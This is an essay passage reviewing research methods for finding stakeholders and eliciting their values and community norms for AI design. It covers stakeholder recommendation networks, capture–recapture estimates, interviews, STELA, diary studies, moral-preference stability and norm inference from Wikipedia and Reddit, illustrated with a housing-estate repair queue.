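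Lim then tested StakeNet, a method that asks known stakeholders to recommend others and ranks everyone by their position in the resulting network. R-bloggers' *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* reanalyses her data. Four rounds of recommendations, starting from 22 names, produced 127 names in 70 roles. Other respondents worked from a prepared list, to which Lim had added the names of unrelated staff, and could suggest additions. This produced 76 names in 39 roles. Lim's team reported that StakeNet had high recall, meaning it found a large share of the reference list. It also identified a critical role that the project had overlooked, an omission that considerably reduced the project's success.

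This is encouraging, but at least 42 of the 127 names were not among the 85 on the reference list. Either people recommended colleagues who had no real stake, or the reference list was incomplete. R-bloggers also found roles on the reference list that nobody filled in the other data, and vice versa, and dropped those roles before comparing the rankings. Its correlations for PageRank, originally designed to rank web pages, were 0.60 for the open recommendations and 0.71 for the prepared list. They measure only how well the method orders the roles that both lists contain.

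Another problem is that all the lists were made after the project ended, by people who already knew about it. If nobody had thought of the night cleaners, whose cards had to open every building, the cleaners would be missing from the documents, the interviews and the recommendations, and the comparison would not show that they had been left out.

In *StakeRare*, Lim and Finkelstein (2012) moved from finding people to finding and ranking requirements. They added collaborative filtering, which shopping sites use to predict what a customer will like from the ratings of similar customers. StakeRare also begins with stakeholders recommending other stakeholders, so even excellent results on requirements would not show whether it finds the night cleaners.

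There is less evidence on language models. Ofsa and Topcu (2025), in *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 to identify the stakeholders in a crewed mission to Ceres, a dwarf planet. Over 25 separate runs, the model identified on average about 7 of the 12 stakeholders on Ofsa and Topcu's own list, and the ones it identified varied between runs. Every run included NASA's administration and mission operations. The model did well on people and organisations that an engineer could talk to but poorly on external systems and the environment, although the prompt had mentioned both.

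ChatGPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its score of 7 out of 12 is no guide to how current models would perform. Scoring would still be a problem with a newer model, because Ofsa and Topcu wrote the list of 12 themselves, so the score measures agreement with two engineers. They also marked some answers as over-specified, such as "NASA Human Research Program", because they belong under a broader entry, in this case mission operations. A more generous marker might have given credit for these.

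The 2025 paper *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* compared students with language models at writing user stories, which are short statements of what someone wants from a piece of software. The students' score depended heavily on how closely a story had to match the reference set. At a cut-off of 0.80, the models together covered 98% of the set and the students covered 53%. At 0.85, the models still covered 98%, but the students covered only 15%. The stricter cut-off probably penalised the students for wording their stories differently from the reference set. The test was also about requirements, and an analyst can write a good list of requirements while overlooking half the people affected.

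Researchers may also shorten a list before using it. *ECHO* (2025) asked a language model to list the stakeholders in an AI hiring tool. The answer included labour unions, advocacy groups and other companies in the industry, along with applicants, executives and developers. To keep its survey manageable, the study retained four groups: applicants, marginalised applicants, the system's developer and the hiring company. This may have been sensible, but recovery depends on the coverage of those four groups, however good the original list was.

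### Estimating how many are missing

When there is no full list of stakeholder groups, the overlap between two independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many groups exist. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose the consultant lists 20 groups that the repair tool could affect. A colleague, working alone, lists 15, and 10 groups are on both lists. Together they have found 25. The consultant found 10 of her colleague's 15 groups, or two-thirds. If she found two-thirds of all the groups there are, then her 20 are two-thirds of 30:

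20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

About five groups would then be missing from both lists.

The calculation assumes that a group on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails if the two analysts have the same blind spots. Suppose there are really 50 groups, including 20 that neither analyst would ever think of. They search the other 30 independently and produce exactly the lists above. The estimate is still 30, so they believe they have found 83% of the groups when they have found half. They can't detect the error from the overlap, because neither list includes any of the 20 hidden groups.

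The estimate can also be too low when some groups are hard to find but not completely invisible. Suppose there are 40 groups, half obvious and half obscure. The consultant finds 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the obscure ones, and her colleague finds 60% and 15%. On average they will again list 20 and 15 groups, with about 10 in common, and they will estimate that about 29 exist. The formula divides by the overlap, which is large for a total of 40 groups because both people tend to find the same obvious ones.

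Inconsistent naming pushes the estimate up. If the consultant writes "families with babies" where her colleague writes "vulnerable households", and they overlook three such matches, the overlap falls to 7 and the estimate rises to about 43. They need to agree on what counts as the same group before they start counting.

Two runs of one language model make a particularly poor pair because both depend on the same training. If a model could only ever find 9 of Ofsa and Topcu's 12 stakeholders, two runs that each found 7 would share between 5 and 6 on average. That gives an estimated total of about 9, so the team would conclude that it had found nearly everyone. Asking a model to play different stakeholders doesn't clearly solve this. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) uses this approach, but warns that simulated stakeholders may miss or misrepresent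 harms rooted in marginalised people's experience. It recommends using them only beforehand, to prompt human discussion.

The consultant would do better to pick a colleague unlike herself, such as the caretaker or a health visitor, and to treat the result as a minimum. For the norm itself, she also has the association's register of 400 households, which doesn't depend on anyone's imagination but leaves out subletters. Missing a group whose expectations match everyone else's would make little difference, but subletters have good reason to see the queue differently, so leaving them out may change her answer.

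## Asking people what they value

Premise 3, that the tenants' answers report the estate's norms, can fail even when the consultant has found the right tenants and they talk willingly and honestly. The question may not bring a norm to mind, or the format may not let tenants express it, so the choice of instrument matters a good deal.

### What each instrument records

In a value-oriented interview, the interviewer prepares questions but also follows up on the answers. She might ask for a judgement (would it be all right for the office to move a family with a baby up the queue?) and then for the reasons, which are the most useful part. "You can't leave a baby in a cold flat" suggests that the cold is the problem, so a dripping tap in the same flat probably gets no priority. Interviews tend to miss what people take for granted. Few tenants will mention that shouting at office staff shouldn't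 move anyone up the queue, because it won't occur to them that a tool might reward it. Interviews also record only each tenant's own view, unless the interviewer asks what the tenant expects the neighbours to think.

Stories can prompt people to consider matters they have had no reason to think about. Value scenarios, which Lisa Nathan and colleagues introduced in 2007, describe life after a technology has been in wide use for years, including its effects on people who never chose it. The consultant could set one five winters from now, when tenants have learned that mentioning a baby gets a plumber sent, and many mention one whether or not it exists. From tenants' reactions, she might learn what proof they think the office should be allowed to demand, which her interviews missed. But the tenants would be reacting to her forecast, and a different story, such as one about a burst pipe on Christmas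 Eve, would have brought out something else.

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes using software to find stories to ask people about. Developers of a self-driving car would start with cautious guesses about what people value, then model the goals, beliefs and possible actions of the car and the people around it. A simulation or systematic search would look for situations where the goals conflict, and stakeholders would comment on them. In a hypothetical example, a car passes a cyclist legally but uncomfortably close. Cyclists who saw this in different light and on different road surfaces might say they also mind the noise and the splashing. This kind of search should find some conflicts that a person writing the stories would miss, but only among the goals that the developers put into the model.

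In photo-elicitation, participants take photographs on a theme and then discuss them in an interview. A tenant trying to show what repairs are like on the estate may photograph a bucket on the landing that three households take turns emptying. A questionnaire would probably not have asked about the bucket. But it is hard to photograph a repairs queue, or an understanding that people who owe rent should wait longer.

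A fixed list gives everyone the same options, which makes the answers easy to count and compare. But it leaves some values out, and it can hide disagreement about the ones it includes. Two tenants might both tick "fairness" when one thinks problems should be handled in the order they were reported and the other thinks the greatest need should come first.

Pairwise choices don't require anyone to name a value. As Bergman and colleagues describe, AI developers have people pick the better of two outputs and use the choices as a reward signal in training. On the estate, choices could measure a trade-off that interviews leave vague. Suppose 80% of tenants choose the Reids over someone who has waited four days, 60% over someone who has waited seven, and 40% over someone who has waited ten. Tenants would then be evenly split at a wait of about eight and a half days. But the choices don't show people's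 reasons. A tenant who thinks newborns are fragile and a tenant who thinks families should come before single people will both choose the Reids over Sam. The consultant won't notice the difference until she includes a frail 80-year-old who lives alone among the options. She also can't test every pair. Five yes-or-no facts about each flat make 32 kinds of flat and 496 possible pairs, so by choosing a few pairs she partly decides which facts can matter.

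In group deliberation, people discuss a question before they give a final answer. It is the only one of these instruments that routinely shows tenants what their neighbours think, and it can also change their own views. It tends to miss views that people won't voice in front of neighbours. For example, a tenant who is behind on his rent may say little when the group discusses whether debtors should wait.

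### The same question in two formats

Suppose the consultant wants to know whether newborns or order of report should matter more. She has 100 tenants with settled views, and on a scale from 1 (unimportant) to 5 (essential) they would rate the two principles as follows:

| Tenants | Newborns first | Order of report |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 5 |
| 40 | 5 | 2 |
| Average of all 100 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

Priority for newborns gets a clearly higher average if her form asks tenants to rate each principle, but they choose order of report by 60 to 40 if it asks which should prevail when the two conflict. This can happen even when every tenant understands the questions and answers honestly and consistently. The averages reflect how little 40 of the tenants care about order of report, while the choice counts each tenant once, however strongly they feel. Two competent consultants could therefore survey the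 same tenants and recommend opposite rules.

If she instead asks an open question, such as what the office should take into account, most tenants might say "whether it's an emergency" and mention neither principle.

The forced choice seems more relevant than the ratings for a repair queue, because the plumber can only go to one flat first. Like the ratings, though, it records only private judgements.

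### Whether a list finds itself

VSD's founders published a list of 13 values that often matter in system design, among them privacy, trust and freedom from bias. In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche criticised this approach, arguing that researchers who start from a list are liable to find the values on it and to overlook or miscategorise the ones that matter locally. They wanted to begin with people's own accounts. In their photo-elicitation studies, which included work with homeless people in an American city, participants took photographs in their daily lives and then discussed them with a researcher, so the photographs partly took the place of a list of values.

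A recent survey illustrates the worry. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, asked 109 people about system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot and that users usually can't see. Participants picked up to five of 13 values from the VSD literature for each of three aspects of system prompts, then rated the importance of all 13. Privacy, freedom from bias, human welfare and accountability ranked highest, each chosen more than half the time. Someone picking five at random would choose any given value about 38% of the time, so these preferences are probably real.

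But the founders' list has no entry for accuracy. Earlier in the same survey, participants had divided 100 points among ten possible benefits of system prompts. Accuracy and reliability got 16.2 points on average, second only to safety and security at 16.3. Participants apparently cared a lot about accuracy but could not choose it from the list of values. This is only suggestive, because a benefit of system prompts is not quite the same as a design value. Neumann and colleagues also let participants explain their choices in their own words, which gave them some chance to mention a missing value.

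VSD's founders reply that the list was only ever a heuristic, meant to remind design teams of values they might otherwise forget. This seems right for design, since a consultant who hadn't thought about privacy would be glad of the reminder before the tool starts asking who has a baby. But the reply is a weaker defence of the recovery claim, because a list can affect the findings without ever appearing on a form. If a tenant complains about nosy neighbours, a consultant with "privacy" in mind will probably ask a follow-up question about data, while a colleague with "courtesy" in mind might ask about manners.

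Photographs reduce this problem but don't remove it, since someone still has to set the theme and name what the pictures show. A sensible compromise is to ask open questions first, then show the list, and record which values came up only after prompting.

### STELA

Even when people aren't given a list of values, the examples they discuss can shape what they say. STELA, the Google DeepMind study of rules for chatbots, is a useful early case because Bergman and colleagues describe in detail how they chose their examples.

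The 44 participants belonged to four groups in the United States: 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each group had two online sessions of 90 minutes between December 2022 and March 2023, with four to six people in each. The study had four stages:

1. Experts on hateful speech listed themes and examples relevant to each group. The researchers used these to prompt a language model to write conversations between a user and a chatbot, hundreds per theme, and selected 6 to 10 for each session. They looked for ambiguous cases, neither obviously harmless nor very toxic.
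2. Before the session, participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's behaviour was on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. They then discussed each conversation with a moderator and rated it again, without seeing each other's ratings.
3. Two of the researchers turned the objections and suggested improvements into rules, and merged similar ones. This left 38 rules.
4. Four experts checked whether the rules were faithful to what participants had said.

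In one conversation, a software engineer from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a PhD scholarship. The chatbot first says he would probably be eligible, then says he no longer counts as underprivileged because he has worked in industry for five years. One participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell and referred him to someone who could. Others worried that a careless answer might put a person off higher education. A strength of the method is that it draws out reasons like these, which participants could not have given by ticking "accuracy".

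The main text of the article gives no results from either round of ratings. Comparing the two rounds could have helped show whether discussion reveals people's views or changes them. If most ratings had barely moved, that would have suggested that discussion reveals them. A large shift would have been harder to interpret, because people can learn something from a discussion or just go along with the group.

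Bergman and colleagues instead compared their 38 rules with three rulesets that developers had written, for Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, and a rule could go into more than one. These are the percentages for six of the categories:

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
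| Helpful | 19 | 5 | 17 | 7 |
| Humble (e.g. avoids unfounded assumptions) | 13 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Factual | 11 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Harmless | 11 | 30 | 38 | 73 |
| Respects human rights | 0 | 11 | 0 | 13 |

Impartiality accounts for 10 of STELA's 47 codings but only 1 of the 121 for the three developers' rulesets combined. (Newer rulesets have since replaced these, so the table doesn't show which rules current models follow.) Bergman and colleagues suggest that people whose experiences others often ignore or play down may especially want a chatbot not to do the same.

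That may be true, but the choice of conversations could explain much of the contrast. The researchers prompted the language model with phrases such as "subtly imply" and "veiled", so participants read borderline slights against their own group and, unsurprisingly, asked for a chatbot that doesn't slight people. If they had read about bomb-making or suicide, harmlessness would presumably have scored much higher. The researchers had good reasons to spare them the worst material, but that choice still affected the percentages.

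The zero for human rights is even harder to interpret. The Claude and Llama 2 rules covered matters such as privacy, political participation and an adequate standard of living, none of which would naturally come up in a discussion of veiled stereotypes. If all 44 participants cared deeply about political participation but each had only a 2% chance of mentioning it unprompted, there would be a 41% chance that nobody mentioned it (0.98⁴⁴). In each group's first session, the moderator asked which themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers to choose conversations for the second session. This probably helped to fill gaps in the kinds of offensive speech shown, but was less likely to prompt discussion of subjects such as voting.

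The same problem affects comparisons between the groups, because each group read conversations based on themes from its own experts. One theme was the description of Latina/o/x people as "illegals", and only the Latina/o/x sessions produced a rule against calling undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens". Women or African Americans might have supported that rule just as strongly if they had read the same conversations. The rules that all four groups produced are better evidence because they came from different material. These included giving accurate information with sources, avoiding harmful stereotypes and not making assumptions about the user.

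So if a rule appears in STELA's list, that is decent evidence that some participants wanted it. Its share of the list is only weak evidence of how much they cared, and a rule's absence is weaker evidence still. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample and preselected conversations leave gaps, and they don't claim the ruleset is exhaustive.

### Asking during use

STELA's participants read about a chatbot but never used it. Some newer studies collect values while people use a system, so that the examples come from their own experience.

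Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, worked with 12 people from a range of academic disciplines who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks before a workshop, participants kept a "misalignment diary" of moments when the model's response didn't fit the situation. They noted what they had asked for, what went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended. In four workshops of about three hours each, they each shared two entries and worked from what had happened to why it mattered, and then to the value at stake. They then designed ways for users to influence a model's behaviour, from sliders for trading off values to daily limits on use.

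The workshop leaders provided no list of values, to avoid priming participants. But they did give a definition with examples, such as wanting to think "critically, creatively", and critical self-reflection was among the values that participants named. That could easily be a coincidence, given how academics talk, but examples can also prime people.

Most diary entries were about ordinary failures. The model invented sources, described code fixes as "bulletproof" when they didn't work, or took so long to produce a figure that drawing it by hand would have been quicker. Other entries described subtler problems. One participant asked broadly about movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another, planning research on mental health, objected when the model suggested that her design involve people in the middle of a crisis. The groups used these incidents to identify values specific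 to research, such as scientific integrity and reliability, and broader ones, such as sustainability and human care.

Arzberger and colleagues report that values rarely came up explicitly and became visible mainly when something broke down or felt uncomfortable. This supports their view that people recognise values in use that they would struggle to state in advance. But participants often had trouble connecting an incident to a value, even with a facilitator and a whole workshop. Some incidents are also weak evidence of anyone's particular values, because nearly everyone would object to an invented source or, on the estate, to a tool that sent the plumber to the wrong block.

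A diary of failures also misses whatever goes well. If the repair tool never rewards shouting, nobody will record that it shouldn't, although this may be one of the firmest norms on the estate. People who don't complain may also still be unhappy. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024) reports that some users who noticed biased or discriminatory statements from their AI companions deliberately left the settings alone because changing them would disrupt the experience. A designer who relied on corrections would have counted these users as satisfied.

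For *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), eight people kept a diary of their prayers for two weeks, with at least five entries a week and interviews before and after. The researchers wanted to know what makes prayer satisfying and how people achieve it, and used the answers to guide designs for imagined AI systems. Because the diaries didn't focus on failures or on an existing system, this approach is more likely to pick up values that nobody is currently violating.

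Researchers can also infer people's values from conversation instead of asking about them. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a bot called Day for about a month. The researchers instructed it to behave like a good friend, without mentioning values. Participants sent 159 messages on average. They also completed a 57-question survey that measures 19 broad values, such as tradition and self-direction (independence in thought and action). A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same survey on their behalf.

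Its answers agreed moderately with people's own, but it overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. When participants compared the two resulting charts without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own answers. One participant pointed to a likely cause of errors: if she keeps talking about her job, Day's impression of her will be all about her job. Casual conversation over-represents the topics people happen to bring up, and a topic such as a boiler may not come up for months.

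The chats did contain some information about the participants' values. Yun and colleagues also had a model answer questions in each participant's place, for example on wealth and on what love means. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, and the researchers converted the ratings to percentages. Answers based on the chats scored 77%, compared with 73% for answers based on the survey and 51% for answers based on neither. With only 20 people, the gap between 77% and 73% could well be noise, so a month of conversation may have added little to a 20-minute survey. The participants were also young (23 on average) and came from the researchers' own networks.

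Even a perfect chart would describe only one person's general values. The consultant could learn from it that Sam cares about tradition, but not whether he expects his neighbours to give up their places for a newborn. Seventeen of the 20 participants also worried about companies using this technology to build profiles of people's values, so tenants might reasonably object to the method before anyone assessed its accuracy.

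The diary seems more promising for the estate. Tenants could keep one through a winter, recording repairs that went smoothly as well as those that didn't. Meanwhile the tool could produce a daily ranking that the crew doesn't act on, and tenants could mark any placing they thought wrong. The consultant should also ask about a random sample of the unmarked placings, since some tenants will have disagreed but not bothered to say so.

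## Whether answers are stable and match conduct

A tenant who marks a placing as wrong in December might accept an identical one in February. He may have changed his mind, or he may never have been sure, in which case his answer is little evidence of what people on the estate already expect. Even a settled answer may differ from what he does when his own boiler breaks. To check premise 3, the consultant therefore also needs to ask people the same thing again and compare what they say with what they do.

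### The same question on another day

Studies that collect moral judgements for AI systems usually ask each person once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, instead asked people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. For each question, people chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only kidney, given details such as how long each had waited and how many years of life each would gain. Six questions appeared in every session, with the details reordered so that people were less likely to recognise them.

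The larger of the two studies analysed answers from 52 people. On three questions with an obvious answer, people picked their usual patient about 99% of the time. On three closer questions, 12–14% of answers went against the person's usual choice. Only five people were perfectly consistent on all six questions.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answer inconsistently. When asked to confirm each choice, they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On close questions, they also took longer when their answer differed from their usual one. Inconsistency was better predicted by how close the choice was for each person, which Boerstler and colleagues estimated from the weight the person seemed to give each detail. Someone who finds two patients about equally deserving has little reason to pick the same one every time.

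Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with many more people. They analysed the 404 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. Each session had 60 choices between patients described by eight features, including child dependents and past violent crimes. Six of the choices appeared twice per session, so each person saw each of them six to ten times.

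Response stability here means the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match their most frequent answer. Someone who picks Patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, or 20% unstable. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was higher on questions where more features conflicted.

An instability of 20% is not small, because it is roughly halfway between perfect consistency and coin-tossing. Nobody can score above 50%, since the most frequent answer always makes up at least half of the total. A person who tossed a coin ten times would score about 38% on average, because about 6.2 of the tosses would land on the more common side. If a person with an instability of 20% picks Patient A 80% of the time, any two of her answers will disagree about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32).

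Boerstler and colleagues also tested how consistent people were across all their answers. They trained a model on each person's choices from each session, then checked how often two models agreed about every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from sessions on different days agreed about 80% of the time, and models of different people agreed about 73% of the time. The small gap between these figures makes people look more erratic than they were. Even a simulated person who followed a fixed rule without error reached only 89%, presumably because one session provides too little data to train an accurate model. The models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, which probably raised the 73%.

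People whose answers are unstable are also harder for an AI system to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared people who were unstable in both their repeated answers and their fitted models with people who were stable in both. A model trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices, though this model did worse than the first for every group. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, since the best possible prediction for someone who picks Patient A 80% of the time is still wrong 20% of the time.

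### Noise or a change of mind

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in a person's answers, which happen because their moral reasoning has developed, from changes with morally arbitrary causes such as tiredness or wandering attention. They argue that an AI system should follow the first kind and ignore the second. This seems right but is hard to apply.

The stability score can't distinguish a real change in someone's answers from random answering, because it ignores the order of the answers. A person who picks A five times and then B five times gets the same score as one who alternates. If someone who answered by coin toss picked each option five times, the chance that all the As would come before or after all the Bs is under 1% (2 in 252). A clean switch is therefore good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show what.

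Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, in which case their early answers are the better guide. Or they may have started with a complicated view and gradually worked out what they cared about, as people do if they construct preferences while answering, in which case their later answers are better. The choices are consistent with both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to know people's reasons.

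The consultant can at least ask tenants why their answers changed. If a tenant said in November that a household with a newborn should go first, and in January that households should be served in the order they reported, she could show him both answers and ask which he stands by. "I misread it" suggests noise. "My sister waited nine days behind other people's babies" sounds more like a change of mind, although he may have thought of that reason only because she asked. Asking him again a month later would help her tell which it was.

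Neither kidney study tested whether a community's norm is stable, because participants gave their own choices and nobody asked them what others would choose or expect. A tenant may waver about newborns and still be sure what her neighbours think. To test the norm, the consultant would need to repeat the matching game and see whether the most common rating stays the same. The studies also covered only days or weeks and used imaginary patients. They are decent evidence that a single interview answer is noisy, but weak evidence about how quickly norms change.

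### What noise does to a majority

Noise in individual answers would matter less if it cancelled out across the estate, and to some extent it does. Suppose 60% of tenants usually favour the newborn and 40% usually favour order of report, but any answer has a 15% chance of coming out the other way. The share who say "newborn" is then:

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.57

A true split of 60/40 looks like 57/43. Equal flipping always makes a split look closer than it is, because the larger camp has more answers to lose. The lead shrinks from 20 points to 14, and this makes a small sample more likely to pick the wrong majority:

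| People asked | Risk of the wrong majority, no noise | With 15% of answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21% | 29% |
| 45 | 9% | 17% |
| 1,001 | Negligible | Negligible |

The noise nearly doubles the risk for a sample of 45, about the size of many interview studies, but hardly matters for a survey of 1,001 people.

Asking everyone twice would let the consultant correct for the flipped answers. With 15% of answers flipped, about 26% of tenants would change their answer the second time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85). From that figure she could calculate the 15% and then the true split: (0.57 − 0.15) ÷ 0.70 = 0.60.

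All of this assumes that both camps flip equally often, and they may not. Perhaps the tenants who favour the newborn find it a close call and flip 30% of the time, while those who favour order of report are firm and flip only 5% of the time. Then:

0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.44

The majority has reversed, and a survey of 1,001 people would almost certainly get it wrong. Such a reversal is plausible because both kidney studies found that people's answers are less stable on questions they find close. Surveying more people wouldn't help, but if she asked each tenant nine times and took that tenant's more frequent answer, the newborn would come out ahead again, at about 54%. Few tenants would put up with that, so she might instead ask them how hard they found the choice.

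### Saying and doing on Wikipedia

The other check is to compare answers with conduct. Wikipedia is a useful place to do this because its volunteers discuss their norms at length and the site records what they do. The two can differ widely. Under a community policy, editors should not "bite" newcomers, yet automated tools brusquely undid many newcomers' first edits, and many of those people left. A system trained on what happened to newcomers' edits might well have learned to treat newcomers just as harshly.

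In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (2018), Zhu, Yu and colleagues adapted VSD to algorithms and tried it on a tool for recruiting members to WikiProjects, groups of Wikipedia editors who work on a topic such as military history. They first posted questions on the projects' discussion pages, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. Organisers tended to say they wanted recruits with some experience. They also cared more about whether someone had edited articles on the topic than whether they knew existing members.

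The team then built the tool and, over six months, used it to recommend 385 newcomers to 16 organisers, who sent 100 invitations. Organisers could also rate each newcomer's likely fit from 1 to 5, so we can compare what they said with whom they invited.

Their conduct matched what they had said about topic but not what they had said about experience. They invited 47% of the people the tool had found by counting recent edits within the project's scope, but only 22% of those it had found through contact with current members. They invited 34% of the experienced newcomers and 32% of the inexperienced ones, and rated the two groups almost equally.

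There is only weak evidence that organisers didn't mean what they said about experience. The percentages can't cover all 385 recommendations, because 100 invitations would be only 26% of those. They probably cover the 229 that organisers rated. With numbers that small, a true gap of ten points in either direction could easily look like a gap of two. Zhu and colleagues also counted anyone with fewer than 100 edits as inexperienced, whereas one organiser had said that the best people to approach were those with several dozen edits about video games. If he invited such people, he would have been doing what he said, but the study might have recorded the opposite.

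Organisers also did not invite 35% of the people they had given the top rating. The organisers may have been busy, or put it off and forgotten, so a missing invitation is poor evidence of disapproval.

This study used survey answers, ratings and invitations as proxies for the norm. These reflect whom an organiser wants, but don't directly show what organisers expect of each other.

In a follow-up, *Keeping Community in the Loop*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 people about ORES, a service that predicts the quality of Wikipedia edits and articles. Five values came up across the groups: ORES should reduce the work of maintaining the site, leave final decisions to humans, suit people's different ways of working, encourage diverse editors, and help to establish which people and algorithms the community can trust. The team used themes from the interviews as a stand-in for the community's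 norm. They posted a draft on a community forum and made minor revisions after feedback, which is a modest check on whether members recognised themselves in it. One interviewee, who had created ORES, was also a co-author, but he took no part in the analysis or in writing up the results.

The interviews show why a log of conduct can mislead. Many editors check recent changes with a program called Huggle, which makes it easy to undo an edit but has no button for fixing one. According to ORES's creator, editors therefore often undo edits that are almost good. Someone who saw only the log might infer that the editors' norm is to remove almost-good edits, when their aim is to improve articles.

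A more extreme case is Patrobot, a bot whose developer had it undo any edit on Spanish Wikipedia that ORES rated as more likely than not to be vandalism. The developer didn't realise that at this setting ORES was wrong about 75% of the time. The bot ran for weeks because the community couldn't turn it off. Smith and colleagues judge that it violated all five values. Someone reading the log from those weeks might think the community had very strict standards.

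Interviews can also help explain conduct that seems to contradict a norm. Wikipedia lets another bot, ClueBot, undo near-certain vandalism automatically, which seems to conflict with the norm of leaving final decisions to humans. But one interviewee said he would welcome a very accurate bot as long as someone had a "stop" button. On that reading, the norm is that humans must be able to overrule the bot, and ClueBot may well comply with it.

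### Removals and upvotes

Other researchers skip interviews and try to infer norms from conduct alone. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied comments that moderators had removed from Reddit's discussion forums, using each removal as a proxy for a violation of the forum's norms.

Removed comments have an advantage over a survey because they show what moderators did, and members may know from experience which comments get removed. But removals, like a diary of failures, reveal only the norms that people break, and it is often unclear which rule a removed comment broke. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) cites the Reddit study for the point that online communities often enforce norms by removing or ignoring a post without explaining why.

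Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, use approval instead of punishment. Their method starts from the idea that replies a community accepts tend to resemble each other. It works roughly like this:

1. Software converts each post and reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together.
2. For a new post, the method finds the most similar earlier posts (150 of them in the main test) and collects the replies to them.
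3. It scores a candidate reply by how densely those earlier replies cluster around it.
4. A language model then trains on pairs of replies, with the higher-scoring reply in each pair treated as the one the community prefers.

To test the scores, they took pairs of replies from seven Reddit forums and checked whether the higher-scoring reply was the one members' votes favored. The scores matched the votes in 57% of pairs on a cooking forum and 72% on a history forum, with the other five in between. Guessing would match 50%, and a model trained on people's actual preferences matched between 65% and 80%. The method did better when the votes were more lopsided, as one would expect if it picks up real agreement.

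So a community's typical replies give some information about what it approves of. But votes are only a proxy for the norm, since people also upvote jokes and answers that happen to suit them. The density score is a less direct proxy, because in this test Gerard and Volkova calculated it from all the replies in their training data, including those that had lost the vote. It therefore measures what is typical, and something typical, such as brushing one's teeth, need not be a norm.

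They also applied the method where they had no preference labels to check against, in support groups for people with eating disorders and in Russian-language communities documenting a conflict. Language models compared its replies with those from ordinary training on the same communities' text, and preferred the new method's slightly more than half the time. The models judged only relevance and whether a reply sounded authentic, so a reply that broke one of the group's rules could still be preferred.

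### A norm known in advance

None of these studies has the true norm to compare its results with. Wynn and colleagues avoid this problem by inventing 48 arbitrary norms, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble", and giving them to small communities of AI agents that discuss exam questions. A newcomer agent that doesn't know the norm tries to join in. If its message breaks the norm, the others answer only "No response." If the message complies, they share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer the questions.

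Newcomers that had only a record of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the norm. They did much better with an added component for working out norms and editing messages to fit them, but results varied a lot with the type of norm and the model used.

In the more interesting test, the other agents had personal habits as well as the shared norm. In one community, the norm was to include a particular symbol, but individual agents also liked to use a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Nobody enforced these habits, but the newcomer's component concluded that every response must contain the symbol and all three habits. Newcomers that followed the norm more reliably also copied more of the habits. They kept copying even when this had drawbacks, for example when opening with a sonnet used up most of a 200-word limit.

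The newcomer was a small model, although some of the components used much stronger ones. The norms were also deliberately pointless, and a model might do better with norms that have a recognisable purpose. But if every message that got an answer contained all four features, even a human analyst couldn't tell from the record alone which one mattered. The newcomer could find out by sending four messages, each leaving out a different feature.

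The consultant faces the same problem with the old caretaker's notebooks. Suppose that nearly every family he moved up the queue had a baby, lived on the ground floor and had asked politely. She can't leave a polite family in the cold as an experiment, but she can ask tenants about a rude family with a baby on the fourth floor. Hypothetical questions are most useful for combinations that are missing from the record of past conduct.

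### Moderators and people who left

A more basic objection to learning norms from conduct is that the record reflects who holds power. Moderators choose what to remove, and people who hated the result may have left. Gerard and Volkova concede that this applies to their own method. They say that acceptance is not endorsement, and that silent readers and former members contribute nothing to the signal.

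Departures can greatly change the measured support for a norm. In a forum of 100 people, 60 might like blunt criticism and 40 dislike it. If 30 of the 40 leave, support rises from 60% to 86% (60 of 70) without anyone changing their mind. An analyst who used only the later posts would find a strong consensus, but could not tell that bluntness had produced it by driving people out.

One reply is that this may accurately describe the forum as it is now, since people who left no longer share the expectations that make up its norms. Norms are still norms when they arise from unequal power, as they often do. On this view, the objection is a reason to think the norm is unfair, but not that the finding is inaccurate. Whether an AI system should follow such a norm is a separate question of legitimacy.

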